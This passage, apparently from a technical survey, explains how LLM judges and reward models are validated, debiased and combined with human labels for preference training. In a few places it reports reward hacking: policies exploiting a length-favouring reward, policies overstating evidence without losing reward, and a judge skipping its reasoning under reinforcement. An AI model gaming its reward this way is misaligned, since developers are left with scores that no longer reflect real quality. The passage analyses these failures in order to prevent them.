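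The order of the judges depends on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. Ranks on MT-Bench mean little, because the kappas of neighbouring judges differ by 0.006 on average and each has a standard error of about 0.015. Scores on JudgeBench are much more spread out, from 0.27 to 0.88, but it tests whether judges can find the correct answer, not whether they can predict which answer people prefer. The team also switched off or limited reasoning in several models, so judges that reason at length may do better.

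### Would another person do better?

Whether a kappa of 0.51 is poor depends on how closely people agree. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reports that three experts agreed with one another on 66% of a sample of MT-Bench pairs, with a kappa of 0.49. These figures also imply chance agreement of a third. The samples differ, but the best judge seems to agree with experts about as often as experts agree with one another.

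Calderon and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a formal test. It needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items.

1. Leave out one rater. On each item, check whose label better matches those of the remaining raters, the judge's or the absent rater's.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the rater, and the share on which the rater does at least as well as the judge.
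3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus a margin. The margin allows for the judge's lower cost. It is 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts.
4. Repeat this for each rater and correct for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half the raters.

Suppose that over 100 items the judge matches the other raters better on 20, the rater it is compared with does so on 25, and they do equally well on 55. The judge does at least as well as the rater on a 0.75 share of the items, and the rater does at least as well as the judge on 0.80. With the expert margin of 0.2, the judge wins this comparison (p is about 0.01 before the correction). With a margin of 0.1 it fails, because 100 items are too few to rule out a deficit of 10 points. So a judge can pass even if it is slightly worse than the people it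 replaces.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models, most of them from 2024, passed the test with some form of prompt. None passed on MT-Bench, although GPT-4o did at least as well as a randomly chosen expert on 77% of items. Each MT-Bench item had labels from only about two experts, so leaving one out usually left a single label to compare with. With so little data, failing the test does not show that a judge is worse than an expert.

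The original test requires the same people to label every item, which rarely happens when hundreds of raters contribute a few labels each. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The method draws three human labels for each item and measures their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. It then replaces one human label per item with the judge's and measures agreement again. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items and passes the judge if it can reject, at the 5% level, a rise in disagreement of more than 10%. For example, if people's agreement is 0.28, their disagreement is 0.72, and agreement with the judge included may fall to 0.208.

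Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%). The figure rises to 47% if a judge can pass with any one of up to five prompts, but repeated attempts on the same items also give it more chances to pass by luck. The task mattered more than the model. Every judge passed on restaurant reviews, and none passed on persuasiveness. LLMs that passed with 300 items often needed only about 100.

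One image dataset has independently known correct labels, so it can be used to check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

The test is least informative when people barely agree. In simulations, a judge that answered at random could pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so the researchers recommend agreement of at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs were below that threshold. The test also can't detect a mistake that the judge shares with the raters. Passing doesn't guarantee that a judge will be useful in training, and a judge that fails may still help if developers correct its errors statistically.

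### Results by subject and rater group

A judge can pass overall and still be consistently weak on some features. When Calderon and colleagues had models assess images of skin lesions, every model that could read images passed the test for colour features, but they struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. Someone who saw only the combined score might trust the judge on asymmetry and borders too.

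*LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026), a study of customer-service voice agents by employees of the software company Sprinklr, found that people and GPT models gave similar average scores for how efficiently an agent used its turns. On two safety measures for telecom calls, the human averages were three to six times the models'. Even the similar averages are weak evidence of agreement, because a judge can match the human average and still misjudge individual conversations.

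Groups of raters can differ in the same way. In the study by Omar and colleagues, four judges passed when tested against the whole pool of raters on 350 conversations about sensitive topics. Only Gemma 3 12B also passed in each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two GPT-5.6 models all failed with Latinx raters. A failure in one group can mean that the judge predicts that group's preferences poorly, or that the group's labels are too few or too inconsistent. More labels from that group would help distinguish between these explanations.

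### Order and repetition

A judge that always chose the first answer would give the same verdict on every run but be useless. Norman and colleagues measured this position bias by showing each pair of answers in both orders and calculating how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. Qwen 3 8B had the highest bias in their study, 0.192, and also the highest repeatability. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest bias, 0.002, while the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.125.

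A judge with a small average order bias can still change many of its verdicts when the answers swap places. MiniMax M2.7 had a bias of only 0.020, but 18% of its verdicts changed. The changes evidently went in both directions, so they mostly cancelled out in the average. Some were probably random, since its verdicts also varied more between identical runs.

The reported bias figures may be too high. Without ties, a judge whose verdict changes on 19% of pairs when the answers are swapped can have a bias of at most 9.5 points, but Qwen 3 8B's reported bias is 19 points. Ties might explain part of the difference. An unbiased judge that rates 10% of pairs as ties picks the first answer 45% of the time, which this measure counts as a bias of 5 points. The share of verdicts that change is therefore easier to interpret.

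The order of the two answers affects most judges more on difficult pairs. The median share of verdicts that changed with the order rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on the harder JudgeBench. For Llama 3.3 70B it rose from 8% to 25%, but for Claude Opus 4.6 it fell from 4% to 2%. A test on easy pairs can therefore miss a bias that affects hard pairs, where developers most need a reliable verdict.

### Length

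On MT-Bench, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in answer length was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Norman and colleagues conclude that length bias has fallen substantially since 2023, at least for the one prompt they used.

A judge can treat length differently from people even if its verdicts have almost no correlation with length. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) defines bias as the gap between a judge's confidence and people's preferences within a group of pairs, such as those where one answer is longer. If people choose the longer answer 60% of the time because it tends to be more complete, an unbiased judge should too, and its verdicts will correlate with length. A judge that chose the longer answer only half the time would show no correlation but would be biased against longer answers.

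People's votes on MT-Bench may well correlate with answer length. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained simple predictors on surface features of the answers, such as length, punctuation and formatting. The best predictor matched 67.4% of the human votes, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers couldn't tell how much of its accuracy came from length. If much of it did, judges that match more than 80% of the same votes should also favour length to some degree, and correlations this close to zero would be hard to explain. Developers should still check the scorer they plan to use, because the reward model in the chat experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues favoured length enough for the policy to exploit it.

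### Favouring related models

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers over equally good ones from other models. It is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may be better. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared the average scores that ten recent models gave their own answers and other answers. Kimi K2.6 scored its own answers 1.09 points higher and GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 higher, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own 0.90 lower. These raw differences mix bias with quality, and the study reports that the apparent self-preference disappeared once controls were applied.

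Having different judges rank the same answer can separate a model's bias towards its own answer from the answer's quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, subtracts the rank that a model gives its own answer from the average rank that outside judges give it. If the outside judges rank the answer third on average and its own model ranks it second, the bias is +1. The answer's quality cancels out because all the judges rank the same text. However, if the outside judges also have answers in the ranking and favour their own, they will rank this one lower, and even a fair model will seem to favour itself.

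Another way to measure self-preference is to look at votes for wrong answers. A judge may vote for its own wrong answer simply because the question is too hard for it, so *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares how often a judge votes for its own wrong answers with how often it votes for those of a similarly capable model. If the judge picks its own wrong answers 40% of the time and the other model's 37% of the time, only the 3-point difference counts as self-preference.

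The bias can extend to related models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites 2025 work that found judges favoured their own family even after adjusting for answer quality, and a 2026 study by Pombal and colleagues that found the same with rubrics. Other research found that judges favour models that behave like them, so a judge from a different company isn't necessarily neutral.

In training, this bias could shift a policy towards the judge's own style. The Olmo 3 team, for example, used Qwen3 32B both to write the preferred answers for one stage and to score chat answers in the next. Developers can check for the bias by taking pairs in which one answer comes from the judge's model family and comparing how often people and the judge prefer that answer.

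### Agreeing for the wrong reason

A judge has construct validity if its verdicts depend on the quality it is supposed to measure. A judge can agree with people without having construct validity. For example, if careful answers in a test set also tend to be neatly formatted, a judge that scores only formatting will agree with people until a policy learns to format careless answers neatly.

Chen and colleagues tested for this by editing scientific claims. A valid judge should keep its verdict when an edit changes only the style and change it when an edit takes the claim beyond the evidence. For example, if the evidence supports the sentence "the method may improve performance in this basin", replacing "this basin" with "all basins" makes the claim broader, and dropping "may" makes it more certain. Three people labelled the edited sentences without knowing which version was the original, and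 the researchers kept only the edits whose majority label matched the intended effect.

Seven automatic judges kept their verdicts on 94.5% of the style edits but changed them on only 31.9% of the edits that altered the claim. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected 56% of the altered claims, and the worst, Llama 4 Scout, detected 9%. On average, judges detected wider scope 38% of the time, greater certainty 26%, and the removal of a hedge such as "may" only 21%. A policy trained with such a judge as its reward could therefore overstate its evidence, usually without reducing its reward.

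These figures probably overstate how much the best judges would miss, because most of the seven judges were small or inexpensive models. The researchers also turned each judge's grades into verdicts using a cut-off strict enough to keep at least 90% of verdicts stable under style edits, which hides some changes the judge did register. Some judges used so few distinct grades that they could not reflect a small change in the claim.

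Labels, like judges, can favor surface features such as length. RewardBench's designers made sure that preferred answers were not longer overall, so that judges couldn't succeed by choosing the longer one. Chen and colleagues found that choosing the shorter answer is now right 59.7% of the time. A predictor that uses only surface features gets 62.4% of RewardBench pairs right, but only 54.7% on RM-Bench, which deliberately varies style within its pairs. On MT-Bench, raw agreement of 85% is 35 points better than guessing but only about 18 points better than the surface predictor. Developers can report the surface predictor's score beside a judge's, and can make both kinds of edit to their own test items.

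### Building a score from about 80 labels

Human labels can also help build the score. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a task description and a small set of human ratings. A language model writes 17 candidate judges, most based on a single criterion or a rubric. AutoMetrics adds existing measures from a library of 48, shortlists 30 candidates and runs them on the rated examples. A regression then selects up to five and weights them to predict the ratings.

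The researchers measured success with Kendall's tau, which is the share of answer pairs that a score ranks in the same order as people do, minus the share it ranks in the opposite order. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.34 means that the score matches people's order on 67% of pairs.

| Task | Plain judge (Qwen3 32B) | AutoMetrics (Qwen3 32B) | Plain judge (GPT-4o-mini) | AutoMetrics (GPT-4o-mini) |
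|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifying sentences | 0.294 | 0.316 | 0.272 | 0.321 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.334 | 0.342 | 0.259 | 0.324 |
| Product descriptions | 0.272 | 0.382 | 0.161 | 0.334 |
| Code edits | 0.025 | 0.145 | 0.069 | 0.160 |
| Travel plans | 0.276 | 0.365 | 0.199 | −0.034 |

AutoMetrics did better than the plain judge in nine of ten comparisons, though some gains were tiny. The paper's headline result is a 33.4% improvement on product descriptions, but its figures, 0.382 against 0.272, give about 40%. With GPT-4o-mini, the method made the score for travel plans useless. The travel dataset has only 72 examples, and results varied widely between runs.

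The method's performance levelled off at about 80 labels on the three datasets where the team tested this, but that does not mean 80 labels are enough for an accurate score. On chatbot helpfulness, the finished score still ordered about a third of pairs wrongly.

To check validity, Ryan and colleagues had a language model deliberately worsen some answers. AutoMetrics gave the worse version a lower score in 81% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. These changes may be easier to detect than the omission of a hedging word such as "may".

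They also used AutoMetrics to improve the prompt of an airline-service agent. The agent's success rate on 25 test tasks rose from 60% to 72% with AutoMetrics and to 68% when the true task result was the reward. The difference between 72% and 68% is well within the margin of error. The labels behind these metrics recorded whether the agent had completed its task, so the experiment doesn't show that 80 human opinions would have worked as well.

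With so few examples, the regression can pick up coincidental patterns that don't reflect quality. In the airline experiment, it selected five metrics, and a later filter removed two because their weights had the wrong sign. The researchers advise having an expert look for other accidental patterns. Metrics built with one model also work less well when run with another, so developers need to rebuild the score when they change the judge.

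Developers still need to test the finished score on new items. A developer who builds it from 80 ratings and then has three people each label the same 100 new items needs 380 human judgements in total.

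## Dividing a limited budget between human and automatic labels

Even a judge that passes these tests makes mistakes, and most developers can afford human labels for only some items. One way to spend the money is routing, which sends people the items where their labels should help most and leaves the rest to the judge. The other is correction, in which people label a random sample and the developer uses it to estimate the judge's average error, then subtracts that error.

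### Sending people the items where they help most

In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) look for the mixture of human and model labels that would train the best reward model, rather than sending people the items that the judge finds hard. They built MultiPref, a set of 10,000 comparisons that each have a human label and a language model's label. There are 2^10,000 ways to divide these comparisons between people and the model, too many to try. Their router, HyPER, therefore uses a performance prediction model to estimate how well a reward model trained on a given mixture would score on a chosen benchmark, and picks the mixture with the highest predicted score.

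Reward models trained on the chosen mixture did 7–13% better on RewardBench than those trained on either kind of label alone, and 2–3% better when picking the best of several answers on other benchmarks. So human labels alone were not the best choice, even with an unlimited budget. Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate complexity or moderate safety concerns, perhaps because the judge labels simple prompts well and human raters also struggle with the hardest ones. But the router assigns prompts to people based on what raises the benchmark score. If the benchmark rewards surface features, as RewardBench partly does, some of the human effort may go into teaching the reward model those features.

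*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) works in rounds and finds the judge's probable mistakes by training a reward model on the judge's labels.

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trains on the labels.
2. The method ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label. A label that contradicts the general pattern ends up near the bottom.
3. The method flips the labels at the very bottom automatically, and people label the pairs just above them.
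4. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the judge labels that the previous reward model agreed with most.

On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, human labels for 6% of the data (about 9,700 pairs) raised the reward model's accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. On Reddit summaries, human labels for 7% (about 6,500 pairs) raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. How the method uses the human labels matters as much as the labels themselves. On the Anthropic data with the weaker GPT-4o mini as judge, five rounds raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. When the method neither repeated the human labels nor left out doubtful judge labels, the same amount of human labelling raised accuracy only to 75.8%.

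However, Xu and colleagues changed many of the "human" labels in these experiments to remove errors. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then flipped every label that differed from the model's prediction (25% of the Anthropic data and 20% of the summaries) and treated the result as the truth. The table shows how often policies trained with DPO on each set of labels beat the supervised model, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge.

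| Labels used for DPO | Anthropic data | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus 6–7% "human" labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF, with 6–7% "human" labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All "human" labels, after flipping | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| All original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |

The flips probably did correct errors, since they improved the policy on both datasets. But they also removed choices that are hard for a reward model to learn, which makes the labels easier for the next reward model to match. A team that bought only 9,700 labels could not have made these flips, because they required a reward model trained on all 161,000. It would have had the raters' original choices, about a quarter of which contradict the labels treated as truth. The experiments show that targeting beats random selection, but not that 6% of real human labels can replace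 the other 94%.

*CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) uses the consistency of the policy's answers to decide which pairs to send to an outside labeller, the oracle. The policy writes eight solutions to each question. A solution with the most common final answer becomes the chosen one, and a solution with the rarest becomes the rejected one. If enough of the eight agree, the pair can go straight into training. The oracle checks 300 pairs per round, including those with the least agreement and some whose answers agree but may still be wrong. The method finds the second kind by looking for questions that the network represents very differently from ones it has already answered correctly. In the fourth round, more than 80% of the pairs chosen this way were wrong.

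After four rounds and 1,200 oracle labels, CoAct had raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K from 23.5% to 43.6%. The best rival method of choosing pairs reached 39.4%. The paper reports that CoAct finished 4 to 8 points ahead of the strongest rival, but its results for two models on three benchmarks show leads of 0.3 to 4.8 points. The oracle was GPT-5 with access to the correct answers, so none of the labels came from people. CoAct also needs final answers that a program can match to find the most common one, so it doesn't suit open-ended tasks such as writing letters of condolence.

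CoAct's theoretical analysis gives a rough exchange rate between the two kinds of label. If a share ε of the automatic labels is wrong at random, each is worth about

(1 − 2ε)²

of a clean label. At an error rate of 10% an automatic label is worth 0.64 of a clean one, and at 25% it takes four to equal one. This holds only if the errors are random, not if the judge has a consistent bias.

### Measuring the judge's bias and subtracting it

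A router sends people the items where the judge is likely to be wrong, so their labels don't show how biased the judge is overall. Measuring that bias requires a random sample, or at least a known probability of selection for every item. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) use known probabilities to combine routing with correction. For each item, their method sets the probability of buying an expensive true label, a cheaper judgement of which of two models' guesses is closer to the truth, or nothing. They prove that some true labels are always necessary. The cheaper judgements are worth buying only if they provide enough information for their price.

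The simplest correction uses one random sample. Suppose a judge compares a new policy with an old one on 10,000 pairs of answers and prefers the new policy 62% of the time. On another 500 pairs, the judge prefers it 60% of the time and people prefer it 53% of the time. The judge seems to overrate the new policy by 7 points, so the corrected win rate is

62% − (60% − 53%) = 55%

Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. Xia and colleagues trace its basic structure to survey research in the 1970s.

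The corrected figure is right on average, but it may not be precise. Let d be the share of items on which the judge and people disagree, and b the judge's bias. The standard error is then

√( 0.62 × 0.38 / 10,000 + (d − b²) / 500 )

The first term is tiny, so almost all the uncertainty comes from the 500 human labels. With those labels alone, the standard error would be 2.2 points.

| Judge and people disagree on | Standard error after correction | Human labels alone needed for the same precision |
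|---|---|---|
| 10% of items | 1.5 points | about 1,170 |
| 15% | 1.8 points | about 790 |
| 25% | 2.3 points | about 480 |

If the automatic judge disagrees with humans on 25% of pairs, the developer would do slightly better to ignore its 10,000 judgements. The best judges on MT-Bench disagreed with experts on about 15% of the pairs that weren't ties. At that rate, 500 human labels combined with the automatic judgements would be as useful as about 790 human labels alone.

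A refinement known as PPI++ prevents a poor judge from making the estimate worse, at least in large samples. It starts from the human result and adds only part of the difference between the judge's two results:

53% + λ × (62% − 60%)

Setting λ = 1 gives the correction above, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. At 25% disagreement, a λ of about 0.48 gives the most precise estimate, a win rate of 54% with a standard error of 1.9 points. Judging a million more pairs would hardly reduce that error, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the human sample.

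### Why a weak judge cannot save more than half

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when the judge is no better than the model it assesses, no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

To see why, suppose the model and the judge each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the judge marks the model wrong whenever their answers differ. In the most favourable case, they never make the same mistake, so the judge flags all of the model's errors, which are 10% of its answers, and wrongly flags another 10%. The squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth is then 0.44. The best correction therefore reduces the number of human labels needed by 44%, so 556 labels give an estimate as precise as 1,000 would without the judge. If the judge makes exactly the same mistakes as the model,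 it flags nothing and saves no labels.

The bound applies to a laboratory whose newest model is at least as good as any available judge. It does not apply to the 10% row in the table, because that judge agrees with people far more often than the new policy wins. In experiments, Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings than the maximum the bound allows.

### Correcting the training loss

A developer can apply the same subtraction to training. Xia and colleagues start with the DPO loss, which is low when the policy favours the answer that the label says is better. Their debiased DPO minimises

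average loss on judge-labelled pairs, using the judge's labels
− average, over human-labelled pairs, of w × (loss with the judge's label − loss with the human label)

The judge also labels the human-labelled pairs. Where the two labels agree, the difference between their losses is zero and the pair has no effect on the correction. If the judge prefers A, the person prefers B, and the policy currently favours A by a margin of 0.5, the loss is 0.47 with the judge's label and 0.97 with the person's. Subtracting the difference of −0.5 adds 0.5 to the total loss. Training can reduce this added loss by shrinking A's lead. In general, each disagreement adds the policy's margin for the judge's choice. Unlike the push from the ordinary DPO loss, this push towards B does not weaken as the policy comes to favour B, so only similar pairs among the judge's labels limit it.

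The weight w matters when different models wrote the answers in the two datasets. A bias measured on one model's answers may not apply to another's, so the method gives more weight to human-labelled pairs that resemble the judge-labelled ones:

w = (probability of the first answer under the judge data's model / its probability under the human data's model) × (the same ratio for the second answer)

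If the first ratio is 2 and the second is 1.5, the pair counts three times. When these probabilities are unknown, a classifier trained to tell the two datasets apart can estimate the ratio. In the team's summarisation test, debiased DPO's win rate was 74.0% without weighting and 74.6% with it, a difference within the margin of error.

The experiments used judges deliberately biased towards the first answer, longer answers or the judge's own style. These judges agreed with the target labels only 63–67% of the time. One fifth of the training pairs had target labels, which came from models rather than people. A sentiment classifier provided the labels for film reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did so for summaries and dialogue. The same models then evaluated the policies, with GPT-6 Luna as a second evaluator for summaries and dialogue.

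| Task | Evaluator | DPO on mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO on target labels only, for every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | Sentiment classifier | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Summaries | GPT-6 Luna | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Dialogue | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |
| Dialogue | GPT-6 Luna | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% |

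The correction helped in every row, closing between 29% and 55% of the gap to a policy trained entirely on target labels. The dialogue gains were 2.6 and 1.6 points, but each win rate has a margin of error of almost 2 points, and each result comes from a single trained policy.

The main comparisons also omit an important baseline: a policy trained only on the fifth of pairs with target labels. In the win-rate example, a judge that disagreed with people on 33% of items would give a standard error of 2.6 points after the full correction, compared with 2.2 points for the human labels alone. Judges as poor as those in these experiments might therefore have added little or nothing to the target labels.

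Debiased IPO avoids the Bradley-Terry assumption. The policy writes new answers during training, the judge estimates how often they would beat the reference policy's, and the method subtracts the bias measured on the human-labelled pairs. On summaries, it scored 69.8% to ordinary online IPO's 65.6% according to Claude Haiku 5.5, but 67.0% to 67.7% according to GPT-6 Luna. A variant with an extra term based only on the human labels scored 75.8% and 72.2%, respectively. At the weight the team used, the extra term also halves the effective KL penalty, so some of the gain may come from letting the policy move further from the reference policy.

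### Leaving some of the bias in

Removing all the bias can cost too much precision. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, remove only part of it, and choose the part that should make the total error smallest. With plenty of judge labels, the best share to remove is

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

Here B is the judge's bias, n is the number of human labels, and S is the variation in human labels that the judge's verdicts don't explain. In the win-rate example with 25% disagreement, B is 0.07 and S is about 0.19. With 500 human labels, a is 0.93, so almost the full correction is worthwhile. With 50 labels, a falls to 0.57. If B were only 0.01 and S stayed the same, it would be worth removing only about a fifth of the bias with 500 labels.

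In training, B and S describe the gradients of the loss, and ABC-Align keeps adjusting the balance between human and automatic labels. This is difficult because it must estimate the judge's bias from the same scarce human labels. If those labels make a biased judge look accurate, the method will give the judge's labels too much weight.

Frankel and colleagues mostly simulated the judge by flipping a random share of a dataset's existing labels. In the hardest reward-model test, the judge was wrong on 20% of pairs, and original labels were available for only 1% of pairs. ABC-Align reached 77% accuracy, compared with 70% for a fully unbiased correction and 64% for training on the original labels alone. In a DPO test with 10% of the judge's labels flipped and original labels for 5% of pairs, the corresponding figures were 72%, 69% and 64%. That test used UltraFeedback, whose original ratings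 came from GPT-4. A third test, on school mathematics with GRPO, used checks of the final answer instead of human labels.

Random flips average out over many labels, which favours a method that relies on the judge. The team therefore also used smaller reward models as judges, whose errors clustered around features such as length and formatting. ABC-Align still came first, by 3 to 7 points. But it also beat using the original labels alone by 5 points when the judge was randomly initialised and agreed with those labels 50% of the time. Such a judge's labels contain no information about preferences, so some of the advantage probably comes from steadier training.

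### When the human sample goes stale

All these corrections assume that the judge's bias on the human-labelled sample matches its bias on the answers now being scored. That bias can change during training because the policy's answers change. Suppose the judge overrates the policy by 7 points at first and by 12 points later, because the policy has learnt a style that the judge scores too highly. Subtracting the old 7 points leaves an error of 5 points, which the standard error does not reflect.

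Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that an outdated correction can make a judge's estimate worse. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but a Mistral Large judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Fiedler then applied a correction from medical testing, which estimates how often the judge accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones and assumes that both rates are the same for every model. The corrected estimate put Gemma 33 points behind, because the judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. A prediction-powered correction with separate human labels for each model put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, which is the right direction but too large a gap.

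Fiedler compared two different models, but a policy may differ just as much from its earlier version after thousands of updates. Reweighting the old sample helps only while the new policy could plausibly have generated the old answers. As the policy changes further, a few pairs get very large weights. To prevent this, Xia and colleagues kept each weight in debiased IPO between 0.8 and 1.25, which also limits how much change in the policy the correction can account for. A wider range gave worse results.

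It is safer to draw a new random sample of the current policy's answers at each checkpoint where the developer relies on the score. At a dollar per label, 500 labels at each of ten checkpoints cost $5,000. Reusing the first sample would save $4,500, but the developer would not find out if the judge's bias had grown.

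## Building reward models and judges that score during training

Once developers have labels from people, a judge or both, they need a model to score the policy's new answers throughout training. It can output a number or a written verdict. Developers usually choose the model that best predicts the labels on held-out pairs, although Lee and colleagues found that a more accurate model can produce a worse policy.

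### A model that outputs a number

A scalar reward model is a language model with a different last layer. The original layer gives a probability for every possible next token, and the developer replaces it with one that has a single output. The network reads the prompt and answer as one text and represents them as a list of numbers, h. The score is a weighted sum of that list, with weights w learned in training:

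r = w · h

Developers fit the reward model to labelled pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, as the InstructGPT team did. To save memory, they can freeze the original network and train only the scoring layer and some small added matrices.

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, tested ten models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. All ten scored below 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best result rose to 0.84 when the models also received each answer's length, toxicity and similarity to the prompt, and whether it was a refusal. However, a policy can easily change how long its answers are or how often it refuses, so a reward that uses these features directly may be easier to exploit.

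The starting model also affects how well a reward model judges. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 judged mathematics better than those built on a Llama model ten times as large.

### A model that writes its verdict

A generative reward model keeps the language model's ordinary output layer and gives its verdict as text, such as "A", "B" or a grade from 0 to 9. An answer-only judge gives the verdict immediately, while a reasoning judge first writes out an analysis.

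Developers can train both answer-only and reasoning judges by imitation. An answer-only judge learns to reproduce the correct verdict, and a reasoning judge also learns to reproduce a stronger model's analysis. Developers can also train a reasoning judge by reinforcement, where it writes several analyses of the same labelled pair and GRPO makes those that end in the correct verdict more likely. This doesn't require analyses from another model, but the training doesn't check whether the judge's reasoning is sound.

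*Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge this way to evaluate answers in two turns. The judge first picks a few of nine criteria and notes possible flaws, then rereads the answers with those flaws in mind. The reward is 0 for a correct verdict, −10 for a wrong one and −100 for malformed output. Without the format penalty, the judge learned to skip the reasoning and give only a verdict.

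Imitation and reinforcement learning can produce very different judges. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) started with a 4-billion-parameter judge that was 60.0% accurate. Imitating a larger model's reasoning raised this to 64.7%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 83.2%. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), imitation came first and produced most of the improvement. The reinforcement learning that followed mainly cut malformed outputs from 5–10% to under 1%.

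A grade can serve directly as the reward, but comparisons must first be converted into a score, such as the share of the other answers in its group that an answer beats. Eight answers to a prompt require 28 comparisons instead of eight grades, and Liu and colleagues found that training took about six times as long.

### What each score costs

A scalar reward model scores a whole answer in one pass and generates no text. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that scoring therefore takes considerably less compute than writing the answer. A reasoning judge must write before it scores. According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), one such judge wrote about 900 to 1,100 tokens per verdict, and generative models were between 5 and more than 100 times slower than scalar ones in published comparisons.

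Jiao and colleagues timed several models on two Nvidia H100 chips. Accuracy is the average over three benchmarks.

| Model | Type | Seconds per item | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | Scalar | 0.015 | 73.9% |
| INF-ORM 70B | Scalar | 0.25 | 78.8% |
| RM-R1 32B | Reasoning, one turn | 10.3 | 81.2% |
| *Think Twice* judge, 8B | Reasoning, two turns | 9.5 | 82.6% |
| *Think Twice* judge, 14B | Reasoning, two turns | 15.9 | 84.2% |

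If an H100 costs $2 an hour, the 8B reasoning judge costs about one cent per item, or half a cent per answer, since each item contains two answers. Scoring 100 million items would cost about $1.1 million, compared with $1,700 for the smallest scalar model. Processing many items at once lowers both figures. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the reasoning judge ran on 32 chips, as many as were used to train the policy.

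Spending more on a generative reward model does not always improve accuracy. *Human-AI Curation Synergy* describes scalar models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, trained on 26 million carefully filtered pairs, that beat generative reward models across seven benchmarks.

### What the benchmarks measure

RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model can pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Its 1,865 prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. About 70% are unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. The ties section has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong one, without strongly preferring red to green, because a policy trained on that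 preference would learn to say "red" every time.

Most of the labels record whether an answer is correct or follows its instructions, not which answer people prefer. For example, programs checked whether answers followed precise instructions, and two language models had to agree on the factual labels. A high score is therefore weak evidence of good judgment on matters of taste.

The best model in the published results was Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter scalar model, which scored 84.1% overall. It scored 96.7% on safety but only 66.3% on precise instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge, scored 79.5%. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, but split each set of four answers into three pairs and left out the ties. GPT-5 without extended reasoning scored 93.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning scored 93.1%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.0%.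 These scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among four. A judge that gets each pair right 93% of the time would prefer the right answer to all three wrong ones only about 80% of the time if its errors were independent.

Later benchmarks cover what RewardBench 2 leaves out. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), Long-form RewardBench uses document-length answers and varies where the error occurs. Personalized RewardBench tests whether a reward model can follow one user's criteria when the answers are similar in overall quality.

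### Whether a higher score means a better policy

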